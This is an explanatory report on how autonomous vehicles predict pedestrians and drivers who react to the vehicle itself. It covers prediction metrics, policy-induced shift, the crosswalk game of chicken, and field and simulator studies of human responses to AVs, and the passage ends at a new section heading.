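# Predicting road users who react to the autonomous vehicle

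## What does it mean for a person to react to the vehicle that predicts them?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives without a human driver. It has to anticipate what other road users will do, such as whether a pedestrian at the kerb will step out or a driver in the next lane will close a gap. If it responded only to where people are now, it would brake too late or never pull out. An AV therefore has a predictor, a model that forecasts the future paths of other road users, and a planner, which uses those forecasts to choose the AV's own path. But the other road users are also watching the AV. They slow down, hurry or step out depending on what it does, which in turn depends on what the predictor forecast for them.

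Engineers usually draw the system as a chain. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a perception stage that finds and tracks objects. The predictor uses those tracks, the planner uses the predictions to choose a path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, trace this division into stages to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the races for driverless vehicles that a US defence agency launched in 2004. The vehicle whose predictor and planner are under discussion is called the ego vehicle.

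### What goes into a forecast and what comes out

A learned predictor takes in the last few seconds of each nearby road user's position, heading and speed, along with a map and the state of the traffic lights. It outputs several possible paths for each road user and a probability for each path. Predicting only one path works poorly because, when a car might turn right or go straight, the model tends to predict a path halfway between the two, which no driver would take.

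Prediction models forecast motion only seconds ahead. In the public benchmark built on Waymo's data, a model receives 1 second of history and forecasts the next 8 seconds with up to six possible paths. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also forecasts up to 8 seconds ahead, according to Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger Waymo research model that takes 5 seconds of history and forecasts the next 11. It generates motion in small steps, much as a language model generates words. For scoring, the researchers draw 64 sample futures and reduce them to 12 representative paths with probabilities.

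Two distances dominate the scoring. Write $s_t$ for where the person really was at time step $t$, $\hat{s}_t$ for the forecast position, and $T$ for the last step. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the two over the whole path, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T\rVert$$

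Suppose a predictor expects a pedestrian to walk briskly across a road, and the pedestrian sets off but then slows.

| Time | Forecast distance from kerb | Actual distance from kerb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 0 m |
| 2 s | 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 3 s | 4.5 m | 2.5 m | 2.0 m |

The ADE is (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1 metre and the FDE is 2 metres. When a predictor outputs several paths, benchmarks often score only the one closest to the actual path. If this predictor had also output a slower path of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres, its "minimum ADE" would drop to 0.5 metres, even if it had given that path a probability of only 20%. These scores also don't measure the consequences of an error. Wang and colleagues point out that an error in predicting someone who veers away from the ego vehicle may be harmless, while an error of the same size could be catastrophic if the person steps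 into the vehicle's path.

### One crossing, taken as a loop

Suppose the ego vehicle is 30 metres from a pedestrian at the kerb and travelling at 10 metres per second. The predictor returns two possible paths, crossing with probability 0.6 and waiting with probability 0.4. The planner has to allow for the crossing, so the vehicle brakes at 2 metres per second squared, which would bring it to rest about 5 metres short of the pedestrian. The pedestrian sees it slowing and steps out. A moment later the predictor runs again on a history that now includes a person with one foot in the road, the probability of crossing rises to 0.97, and the vehicle stops.

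The pedestrian crossed after the vehicle slowed, as forecast. But if the vehicle had forecast waiting and held its speed, the pedestrian might well have waited, and that forecast would also have been correct. Each forecast helps cause the behaviour it predicts, because the vehicle chooses its speed based on the forecast and the pedestrian reacts to that speed.

The loop can also cause problems. If the forecast keeps switching between crossing and waiting, the vehicle repeatedly brakes and releases. Wang and colleagues note that such inconsistency can confuse the people around it and make them hesitate or take risks. The predictor then uses their hesitation as input for its next forecast.

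Suppose the same crossing was recorded with a human driver who did not slow down, so the pedestrian waited. When a developer tests a new predictor on this recording, the pedestrian waits every time, whatever the predictor outputs and whatever a planner would have done with that output. This is open-loop evaluation, which scores forecasts against recorded traffic that cannot respond to the ego vehicle. Closed-loop evaluation scores the system while it drives among road users who can respond, on a road or in a simulator. Good open-loop scores are often a poor guide to closed-loop performance.

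People in recorded traffic yield to each other, bluff and change their minds, and a predictor can learn a good deal from these reactions. But the recordings contain no responses to the plans of the vehicle under test. In the Waymo scaling study, Baniodeh and colleagues trained their model on 5.6 million miles driven by human safety drivers, excluding all semi-autonomous and fully autonomous miles as a quality measure. The model could therefore learn how people in San Francisco or Phoenix respond to a careful human driver, but not how they respond to a vehicle using the model.

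### Two timescales, and a shift that is neither

A little notation makes it easier to say what changes when the AV takes over. Let $h$ be the recent history of the scene, $a$ the path the ego vehicle takes, and $y$ what the pedestrian does. Let $r(y \mid h, a)$ be the response: the probability of $y$ if the vehicle takes path $a$. The vehicle's policy $\pi(a \mid h)$ is the rule by which it turns what it observes into actions, predictor included. Then the behaviour that anyone will observe around this vehicle is

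$$P_\pi(y \mid h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\; r(y \mid h, a)$$

provided that $h$ holds everything on which both the driver and the pedestrian acted, which is a strong assumption. A predictor that ignores the ego vehicle's future path, and learns from recordings, learns the left-hand side with the human drivers' policy in place of the AV's.

An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose pedestrians on a certain street cross 90% of the time if a vehicle brakes for them and 10% of the time if it holds its speed. Human drivers there brake for 30% of waiting pedestrians, so in the recordings 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% cross. A cautious AV that brakes 90% of the time will see 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% cross. A predictor that perfectly matches the recordings it was trained on will still predict 34%, which is 48 percentage points too low, even though pedestrians respond to braking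 just as they did before. The error comes entirely from within-encounter reaction, which is a person's response, over seconds, to what the vehicle is visibly doing.

Long-run adaptation is a change in $r$ itself, as people acquire new habits or expectations over many encounters with AVs. For example, the accepted gap, the space or time a person judges sufficient to cross or merge in front of a vehicle, could change. Suppose that after a year of AVs that reliably stop, when an AV holds its speed, people on the same street step out in front of it 30% of the time instead of 10%. The overall crossing rate rises only from 82% to 84%, but the dangerous case, a person in the road ahead of a vehicle that is not braking, rises from 1% of encounters to 3%. An error score averaged over all crossings would hardly reflect this increase.

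Both effects are forms of policy-induced shift, a change in the distribution of human behaviour caused by the vehicle's own policy. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (Hagenus, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2024) uses "distribution shift" more broadly, for any difference between training and test data, and notes that the USA, Western Europe and East Asia dominate the available datasets. Ordinary distribution shift has causes other than the vehicle's policy. For example, a predictor trained in Phoenix will do worse in snow, or in a city with different road layouts and driving customs, however the vehicle drives. Collecting more data from that city or weather is a reasonable remedy. It helps less with policy-induced shift, because the data describe people's responses to the policy that was running during collection. In practice the two kinds of shift can occur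 together. A city where AVs have driven for years differs from one where they arrived last month partly because of the AVs.

The two timescales also require different evidence. A researcher can observe a within-encounter reaction in an afternoon at one junction, but to study long-run adaptation they need to observe the same population repeatedly over months or years and rule out other explanations for any change in behaviour.

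A system can fail by ignoring the ego vehicle's influence, as though $r$ did not depend on $a$. *Pixel State Value Network for Combined Prediction and Planning in Interactive Environments* (2023) observes that systems built as a chain often do this. A system can also model the influence incorrectly. If drivers in the recordings braked because people were already stepping out, a model may treat the braking as the cause of crossings that would have happened anyway. Or a system can model the influence correctly for today's pedestrians, but its predictions become wrong when they learn from the vehicle and change their behavior. This last failure is an example of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it is meant to predict.

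### The freezing robot

Ignoring the influence causes problems even when every individual forecast is correct. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) gives the standard demonstration, in which a robot moves through a crowd and its planner treats people as moving obstacles. Past a certain level of complexity, the planner finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. Engineers had tended to blame uncertainty: the further ahead a model forecasts, the wider the region where each person might be, until the regions fill the room. On that view, more precise forecasts would keep the robot moving.

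Trautman and Krause argued that better forecasts of individuals would not stop the robot from freezing, and Trautman (2013) gives the full argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*. Even a planner that knows the exact path each of $n$ people will take must fit the robot through the space those paths leave free. The room stays the same size, so as $n$ grows the free space shrinks, and even the best route has a rising total of length and collision penalties. Uncertainty makes this worse by spreading people's predicted positions over more of the room. Better forecasts can therefore only raise the density at which the robot freezes.

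People get through such crowds every day because others make room. Two friends walking side by side will move apart for someone coming the other way, but a forecast that leaves out the oncoming walker shows them staying together. Trautman instead forecast the robot and the people together, using a joint distribution that gives little probability to any combination of paths in which two of them come too close.

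The 488 test runs took place at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. At densities near one person per square metre, the fullest version of the cooperative model did about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The problem is therefore worse than "freezing" suggests, because evasive manoeuvres can themselves be dangerous. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way. These results are good evidence about one indoor robot in one dining hall. The numbers don't carry over to a car trying to merge into a dense lane, but the logic does, because no gap there is long enough unless somebody opens one.

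The opposite mistake is to assume that everyone will give way, which can lead a planner to push ahead. Trautman also considered forecasting people's paths conditional on the robot's path, but rejected it for crowds because it assumes that the robot can fully control the people around it. The joint model is safer because, as the robot nears someone who is not yielding, the person's observed movement outweighs the prior expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around. This depends on the correction happening quickly enough, and there is less time for it at road speeds. Driving researchers nonetheless make wide use of forecasts conditioned on the ego vehicle's plan.

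### Prediction and planning in the systems of 2026

Developers now differ in how much they separate prediction from planning. Zoox's account of its safety case (2026) still describes software that perceives the surroundings, predicts other road users' behaviour and plans a safe path. Waymo has merged much of this sequence. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single "World Decoder" that both predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the vehicle, and a separate onboard layer that then checks those paths. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) also shows one decoder producing both driving actions and predictions.

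Merging the stages lets a model represent reactions. In the design that Baniodeh and colleagues studied, each road user's next small movement depends on everyone's earlier movements, including the ego vehicle's, so a sampled future can contain a pedestrian who steps out after the vehicle slows. When the researchers had the model drive in simulation, though, they fine-tuned it to output only the ego vehicle's path, so anything it had learned about other people's responses was implicit in the choice of path. It sampled 128 candidate paths, chose one based on closeness to the consensus and a bonus for progress, followed it for a tenth of a second and then repeated the process.

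*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's Alpamayo turns camera images and the vehicle's recent motion into a written chain of reasons for a driving decision, and then into acceleration and curvature values that define the vehicle's path. A prediction about a pedestrian may appear in the text or stay inside the network, where nobody can score it with average displacement error (ADE).

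Waymo reports that its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manually driven mileage, and that it trains on the autonomous miles. Its training data therefore include real responses to an AV, unlike the data in the scaling study. But people were responding to the software versions that drove those miles, and an update that brakes slightly earlier or later gives them different behavior to respond to.

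## Do pedestrians behave differently around autonomous vehicles?

The best-known prediction about pedestrians and AVs is that people will walk out in front of the vehicles because they know the vehicles will stop. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, derived this from game theory by treating a crosswalk as a game of chicken. A pedestrian and a car reach the crosswalk at about the same time. Each gets through sooner by going first, but they collide if neither gives way, so going is the better choice for each only if the other will wait.

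A pedestrian can't be sure that a human driver will yield. The driver may be drunk, distracted or indifferent to the law, and the pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision. According to *driving change*, an article from UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball then worked, the model predicted that pedestrians would give way to a conventionally driven car but assert their right to cross in front of a self-driving one.

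### The crosswalk game with numbers

Suppose that crossing now is worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and a collision costs 100. These values are only illustrative. Let $p$ be the probability that the vehicle yields, and assume for now that a vehicle that doesn't yield always hits the pedestrian. The expected value of stepping out is

$$p \times 1 - (1-p)\times 100 = 101p - 100$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than 100/101, or about 99.01%.

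| Chance that the vehicle yields | Expected value of crossing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | −4.05 | Wait |
| 99% | −0.01 | Wait |
| 99.9% | +0.899 | Cross |

A driver who yields 95 times out of 100 is considerate by most standards, but the pedestrian should still wait. Pedestrians change their behaviour only when a vehicle is almost certain to yield, and an AV could plausibly be that reliable. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a blog post about the paper, describes an imagined 2050 in which Manhattan, San Francisco and downtown Phoenix are gridlocked as a result.

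The pedestrian also has to know which vehicles are AVs. The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports Millard-Ball's point that people who can't tell AVs from other cars may keep waiting. With the same numbers as before (AVs yield 99.9% of the time and human drivers 95%), AVs would have to make up about 82% of the traffic before stepping out was worthwhile if all the cars looked alike. But today's robotaxis carry conspicuous sensors, so a pedestrian who knows what to look for can already apply the 99.9% figure to them.

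A pedestrian can take one step, watch the vehicle and jump back, so assuming that they must commit fully overstates the danger of crossing. If stepping out in front of a vehicle that doesn't yield leads to a collision one time in ten, and otherwise to a retreat worth 0, the yielding rate above which stepping out is worthwhile falls from 99% to about 91%. Stepping out is then worthwhile at 95%. Even a modest rise in yielding could therefore encourage people to test vehicles with one foot in the road, well before they are confident enough to walk straight out.

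The analysis above concerns what a pedestrian should do, given certain beliefs and values. Researchers have so far tested whether people behave this way with questionnaires, simulated crossings and observations on a few real streets, and the results mostly do not show the boldness that the game predicts.

### Stated intentions and simulated crossings

In surveys, most people say they would be cautious. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports a survey of 153 people about crossing in front of a fully self-driving vehicle. If the vehicle had no display to signal its intentions, only one person said they would cross at once. Sixty-three would wait for it to stop and then cross in front, 33 would cross when it slowed, and another 33 would cross when they were sure it had detected them. With a display, 13 would cross at once.

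These answers fit a population that doesn't yet trust AVs, but people also tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Zhao and colleagues (2022) also measured intentions, in an Australian survey of 493 people. A sample of that size is good for finding out which attitudes go with a willingness to cross, but it can't establish how many respondents would actually step off the kerb, or whether any would change their minds after a month of living with AVs.

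In *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 participants virtual-reality video of a convoy of automated trucks and asked when they would cross. On average, people watched five gaps before they started to cross, and they accepted a gap of about 5.35 seconds. Because the trucks were automated, we can't tell from this figure alone whether people would have left more or less time in front of human drivers.

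In Ye and colleagues' study, participants who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk in crossing, and perceived risk was the strongest influence on the gap they chose. If years of uneventful encounters raise trust, pedestrians could see less risk and accept shorter gaps. But the study compared different people at one time. Those who already trust automation may be bolder for other reasons, and participants who often broke traffic rules in daily life also accepted shorter gaps.

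In simulators, pedestrians also accept shorter gaps when vehicles are faster, a habit unrelated to automation. Ye and colleagues describe a study in which Tian and colleagues had 60 people cross in front of simulated automated vehicles travelling at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, with gaps of 2 to 5 seconds. A car 4 seconds away is about 45 metres off at 25 miles per hour and about 63 metres off at 35, so the faster one looks smaller and seems to grow more slowly. An AV that drives faster or slower than local drivers will therefore change the gaps people accept, even if nobody notices that it is an AV.

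In a simulated street-crossing experiment in 2021, Dommes and colleagues found that people hesitated in front of AVs but accepted shorter gaps in some traffic that mixed AVs with conventional cars. Mixed traffic may be especially hazardous because a person who steps out expecting the AV in the near lane to stop still has to cross the far lane, where a human may be driving.

None of these simulated vehicles could hurt anyone. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) used a real one, which carried one passenger and had to be limited to 0.2 metres per second. To slow the pedestrians by a similar ratio, the researchers told them to put one foot on every floor tile. Each of the 27 participants crossed 20 times. When a conflict arose, the vehicle's software chose at random between full speed and half speed, using probabilities from a game-theoretic model of the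 encounter, so the vehicle didn't always give way.

Pedestrians went first in 57% of the moments of conflict. This figure is a poor guide to how often they would go first on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer whenever the pedestrian went first and further away whenever the vehicle did. That procedure produces many close contests and pushes the result towards an even split.

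Soni and Fox then calculated that the model matched what people did if a collision seemed as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle's own software assumed 100. At that speed a collision would hardly hurt, and the 3 seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of having a vehicle very close. The participants also knew that a human operator on board could cut the power. The operator did so three times, and each time the participant admitted to deliberately testing the operator and said they would not have been so aggressive otherwise. These incidents fit Millard-Ball's reasoning, since the participants pressed on because they were confident that someone would stop the vehicle, but there were only three in 540 crossings.

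### Hidden drivers on real streets

Before driverless cars were common, researchers studied how people on the street reacted to them by disguising human drivers as car seats. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method at Stanford University. The driver wore a costume of wire mesh and papier-mâché under an ordinary seat cover, looked out through dark fabric and held the bottom of the steering wheel. The car had a lidar and cameras on its roof and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

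The team filmed 67 people, 49 of them at a crosswalk by a car park exit and 18 at a traffic circle popular with cyclists. Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 24 had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver and 26 thought it was driving itself. Yet nearly everyone crossed normally. Only two people clearly avoided the car by walking around it, both on a day when the hidden driver deliberately stopped late and then started moving again as people stepped out. Some others paused, slowed down or looked for a driver that day.

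Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *On face value*, repeated the exercise with 520 pedestrians at the University of Nottingham in Britain. Their hidden driver followed a circuit with three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point and gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. The study mainly compared three external displays, one of them a cartoon face, with no display at all. In all four conditions, over 80% of pedestrians maintained their speed while crossing, and only four people in total crossed behind the car. A few stopped to take photographs, and some waved in thanks even though they could see no driver.

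Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 25 hadn't noticed the display before they started crossing. When the researchers asked what had mattered most to their decision, about 80% of the answers concerned the car's speed, distance or position. This is good evidence that people were reacting within the encounter to what the car was visibly doing, much as they would with any car.

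It is much weaker evidence that people treat AVs and human drivers alike, since neither study sent the same car round the same route with a visible driver. Even with that comparison, there would have been little room for an AV to make pedestrians bolder. In both studies they were on or near marked crossings, usually with the right of way, and the car stopped for them. Almost everybody already crosses in front of a human driver who has stopped at a zebra crossing. The bolder behaviour Millard-Ball predicts would show up where people now hold back, such as mid-block or against a red light.

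Another problem is that pedestrians may not realize a car is driving itself. In Nottingham, only 33 of 64 survey respondents were sure that the car was driving itself, and another 20 were unsure. A researcher sat in full view in the back, and the team had added nothing to the car specifically to suggest that it was driverless. If many people in a sample took the car for an ordinary one, any difference in how people treat AVs would look smaller.

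Both studies also took place on university campuses, over a few days, with a vehicle that people found novel. Studies like these can't detect long-run adaptation, but they can observe people learning how the vehicle behaves. One Nottingham respondent had seen the car earlier and was "curious to see if it would stop or not". Large and colleagues note that earlier field studies also recorded aggression towards supposedly driverless cars and people playing with them to test the sensors. Some people do experiment, but we don't know how many would change their habits based on what they learn.

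### Near-misses, robotaxis and the missing count

Robotaxis have since become ordinary traffic in several American cities, so researchers no longer need a costume to imitate one. But it is hard to find published counts that compare how pedestrians behave around working robotaxis and around human drivers on the same streets. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (Pu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It looked for near-misses in Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 traffic recordings from six US cities, each 11 seconds long.

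Pu and colleagues projected the curved paths of vehicles and pedestrians forward and kept the cases in which a collision was less than 5 seconds away for at least one second. This gave them 411 conflicts with an AV and 2,404 with human-driven vehicles. They trained two models to imitate the pedestrians, one for each kind of vehicle, and compared them. People reacted faster to AVs and crossed more slowly in front of them. In many simulated encounters, the pedestrians modelled on AV conflicts yielded more often and had fewer conflicts.

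These results point towards greater caution, the opposite of what the crosswalk game predicts. But "AV" here means the car that carried the recording equipment, and the data don't record whether software or a person was driving it. If that car drove more gently than the traffic around it, pedestrians may have been responding to the gentle driving. The imitation models use only positions and speeds, so any other difference between the two groups, such as the type of street or how clearly the sensors could see the pedestrian, shows up as an effect of the vehicle type. The comparison of conflict rates also relies on encounters that the models generated, so errors in either model would affect it. And because the sample contains only near-misses, it can't show how often people choose to step out.

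Stories of the opposite kind are common. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* describes a hypothetical man in Phoenix who crosses against the signal, certain that the Waymo will stop for him. The essay warns that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers are beginning to learn that an AV will yield even when it has the right of way. That may well be true, but the essay offers no figures. People also walk out in front of human drivers every day, but those incidents are rarely written about.

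To produce a useful count, observers would first need to define the behavior, for example stepping into the road less than 3 seconds ahead of a vehicle that has the right of way and has not begun to slow. They would need to record every encounter with an AV, including the uneventful ones, and every encounter with human-driven cars at the same crossings and times of day, matched for speed and distance. To detect long-run adaptation, they would have to repeat the count over months or years and also watch a similar city without AVs, in case people were becoming bolder everywhere.

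The sample would have to be large because the behaviour is rare. Suppose people step out dangerously in 1% of encounters with human drivers and 3% of encounters with AVs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 770 encounters with each kind of vehicle, and more if the same people appeared repeatedly. In a sample of 67, like the one at Stanford, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of encounters has about an even chance of not appearing at all.

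Crash statistics can't replace a count of how pedestrians behave around autonomous vehicles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Pedestrians could have become more reckless, more careful or neither over those miles, since a vehicle that brakes well can make up for a lot of recklessness.

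### When the vehicle predicts that the pedestrian will wait

Waymo's cars did not always yield to a pedestrian at one San Francisco crosswalk in late 2024, although the crosswalk game assumes that an AV always does. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist for the Washington Post, repeatedly stepped off the kerb there, stopped and waited to see what the cars would do. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, which reproduces parts of his column and video, reports that he tried this more than 20 times and that the cars stopped about three times in ten. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that Fowler recorded more than a dozen failures to yield in one week.

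Fowler tried crossing at busy and quiet times, alone and with another person, but couldn't work out why the cars stopped only some of the time. Only darting into the street reliably made them stop. The stopping rate is also imprecise. If the cars stopped 6 times out of 20, the true rate at that crosswalk could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. Fowler acknowledged that many human drivers don't stop either, but a comparison would require counting how often they stop at the same crosswalk.

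Waymo replied that its cars check for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, including forward motion, and take into account the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car may keep going if the cars beside it aren't yielding. This may be safer, because a pedestrian who walks out in front of a stopped car can be hit by a moving one in the next lane. The company didn't admit to breaking any law, but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement in how it interacts with pedestrians".

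Fowler objected that California law requires cars to stop for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, whatever a company's software predicts the person will do. Phil Koopman, who researches AV safety at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed that the cars should stop. According to Slashdot, he suggested that Waymo's cars could stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road surface in a marked crosswalk, which might encourage human drivers to do the same. Fowler also pointed out that under California law at the time, a driverless car couldn't get a meaningful traffic ticket.

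Fowler stood still to find out whether the car would stop, but the software treats a lack of forward motion as a sign that a pedestrian isn't about to cross. So the car drives on and the pedestrian stays put, which makes the forecast look correct even though the pedestrian wanted to cross.

Waymo's driving reportedly became more assertive later, but the evidence is thin. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, a short undated item based on a Daily Mail story, says that William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo car creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. It also says that Waymo aims for assertiveness so that its cars blend in and are more predictable. One sighting can't establish a change across the fleet, but the stated aim makes such a change plausible.

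### How a change in the vehicle's policy changes what people learn

Through repeated encounters, pedestrians build up their own rough predictor of the vehicle, and it describes whatever policy the vehicle has been following. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for learning from experience, gives an idea of how long this takes. After $s$ yields in $n$ encounters, it estimates the chance of another yield as

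$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

A person who has seen 20 yields in 20 encounters estimates a 95% chance of a yield, which is still too low to justify stepping out in the crosswalk game with full commitment. Passing the 99.01% threshold takes 100 yields in a row, or 200 yields if there has been a single refusal. Occasional refusals can therefore strongly discourage stepping out, which is why some planners keep a small chance of not yielding. Real people don't count so carefully, and they learn from friends, news stories and videos, so the habit of stepping out could spread much faster than this calculation implies.

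A policy change is most dangerous for people who learned the old policy well, and developers don't usually announce such changes to pedestrians at the roadside. Suppose a fleet has yielded 99.9% of the time, and an update makes it more assertive, so it yields 95% of the time. A pedestrian who keeps crossing on the old expectation goes from an expected gain of 0.899 to an expected loss of 4.05. By Laplace's rule, someone who had seen 1,000 yields in a row would need about 220 more encounters, 11 of them refusals, before their estimate fell below the threshold for crossing. One near-miss would teach most people faster, but at the risk of injury.

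People also learn how to make the vehicle stop. If a fleet stops for anyone who stands at a crosswalk, people learn that standing there is enough. But if it stops only for people who are clearly moving forward, those who hesitate see it drive past, and those who dart out learn that this makes it stop. A policy like the one Fowler met could train people to step out more abruptly, which leaves the vehicle less time to brake. People who always wait at the kerb learn less, because they never find out whether the car would have stopped for them.

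This is still mostly an argument from incentives, because the street studies describe only people's first encounters with an unfamiliar vehicle.

### Pedestrian models with no memory of past encounters

Developers test AVs against simulated pedestrians, so it matters whether those pedestrians can learn. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the most complete models so far. Its pedestrian is simulated in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and can stop, walk, run or step back. It receives imprecise estimates of the distance, speed and acceleration of the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, and reconsiders its action every 0.3 seconds.

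The model learned by trial and error. It earned 40 points for reaching the other side and lost 120 for a collision, with smaller penalties for delay, for running or stepping back, and for coming within 3 metres of a vehicle. It developed ten behaviours known from studies of real pedestrians. For example, it hesitates more in dense traffic, accepts shorter gaps after a long wait and sometimes starts to cross and then retreats. It collided with a vehicle in 7.5% of 10,000 test crossings, which is far more often than real people do but less often than the standard CARLA pedestrian, which collided in 23.3%.

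The model's input doesn't include whether a vehicle is automated, so the simulated pedestrian responds the same way to a robotaxi and a taxi on the same path. During training, the researchers also switched off yielding to pedestrians so that the model couldn't rely on vehicles giving way, though cars still slowed for traffic lights and congestion. The simulated pedestrian becomes more impatient as it waits at the kerb, but it carries no experience from one crossing to the next, so it stays just as wary however often vehicles yield to it.

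When Wang, Ebel and colleagues continued training the pedestrian model in traffic that was slower, sparser and much more likely to yield, its simulated pedestrians hesitated less, abandoned fewer crossings and walked across more directly. This resembles long-run adaptation, but all three traffic conditions changed at once, so the effect can't be attributed to yielding alone. The retrained model also behaves the same way around all vehicles. On a street where robotaxis nearly always yield and human drivers often don't, a model that can't tell them apart will learn a compromise that is inaccurate for both.

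The two models that Pu and colleagues trained distinguish AVs from human-driven cars, but each stays fixed after training, so neither can represent someone who gradually comes to trust AVs. The game-theoretic model that Soni and Fox tested makes each decision from the current positions alone. Their experiment could have shown some learning, since each person met the same vehicle 20 times, but they pooled the crossings to fit a single collision cost, and the changing start positions would have made any trend hard to interpret.

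To represent learning about AVs, a simulated pedestrian would need a way to tell what kind of vehicle it faces and an estimate of how likely that kind of vehicle is to yield, which it updates after each encounter and carries over to the next. Laplace's rule would be enough for a first version. This is fairly easy to add to a simulator, but choosing realistic values for how fast people learn, how much they forget and how far they generalise from one company's cars to another's would require repeated observations of the same pedestrians. Without those values, a developer who tests a more assertive policy in simulation will be using pedestrians who have no expectations that the policy could violate.

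## Do drivers behave differently around autonomous vehicles?

Drivers interact with AVs in more ways than pedestrians do. They follow AVs, overtake them, cut in ahead of them and meet them at junctions. A driver who pulls out in front of an AV takes much the same gamble as the pedestrian in the crosswalk game but has less to lose, since a slow collision that would badly hurt a pedestrian may only dent a car. So if people take advantage of AVs because they are cautious, drivers have more reason to do so than pedestrians.

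Researchers have had ordinary drivers follow AVs on test tracks, and companies have published recordings of thousands of encounters on public roads. In the track experiments, researchers controlled what the AV did, but each experiment involved only 9 to 18 people. The recordings include far more drivers, but researchers did not set the AV's speed or how much room it left.

### Following an AV on a test track

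Studies of how drivers follow other cars usually measure time headway, the time between the car in front passing a point and the car behind reaching it. At 60 kilometres per hour, a headway of 1.5 seconds corresponds to 25 metres.

*Influence of Autonomous Vehicles on Car-Following Behavior of Human Drivers* (Rahmati et al., 2019) describes the best-known experiment, which took place at Texas A&M University. Three cars drove in a line, with the participant driving the last. The first car repeated speeds recorded on a Los Angeles freeway. The middle car followed either a human driver's recorded speeds or the smoother speeds an automated controller would have chosen. Nine people drove behind five speed profiles of each kind. According to Zhang and Talebpour's *Characterizing Human–Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2023), nobody told them what kind of car they were following.

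Rahmati and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the two conditions. In Texas A&M Engineering's *Transportation Research Board recognizes graduate students for contribution to field* (2019), Rahmati said that drivers felt more comfortable behind the AV, followed it more closely and worried less about a crash.

Later analyses of the same nine drivers make it doubtful that they followed the AV more closely. Mahdinia, Mohammadnazar and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic*, found that people drove more steadily and used less fuel behind the AV's speed profile. They also had a longer time to collision, which is the time until the two cars would touch if both held their speeds. But Zhang and Talebpour say that analysis did not give sufficient evidence of a difference in spacing.

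Zhang and Talebpour compared the records again using dynamic time warping, which stretches two records in time until similar patterns line up and then measures the remaining difference. Spacing differed more than speed, acceleration or headway did. However, this measure can't show whether one driver was closer, and two runs behind the same leader would also differ somewhat.

Zhang and Talebpour then fitted a standard car-following model, which gives each driver a preferred headway. This headway averaged 1.52 seconds behind the human profile and 1.53 seconds behind the automated one, a difference of about 13 centimetres at 60 kilometres per hour. When the model included random variation in acceleration, only the size of that variation changed clearly, from 0.38 to 0.11. They conclude that the standard model fails to capture the change in behaviour. A simpler reading is that people kept about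 the same distance and drove more smoothly because the car ahead did.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, had 10 drivers follow an AV and a human-driven car at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with 14 runs each. When the two cars looked alike, the researchers found no significant difference in how people followed them. When drivers could tell the AV apart, some kept closer to it ("AV-believers"), some dropped back ("AV-skeptics") and others drove as usual ("insensitive drivers").

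The average reaction in a mixed group like this could be close to zero even if most drivers reacted strongly. But the researchers sorted the drivers with a clustering algorithm that always returns the number of groups the user specifies, and with 10 drivers a group might contain only two or three. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reactions vary than that drivers fall into three types.

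### Does the car's identity matter, or only its motion?

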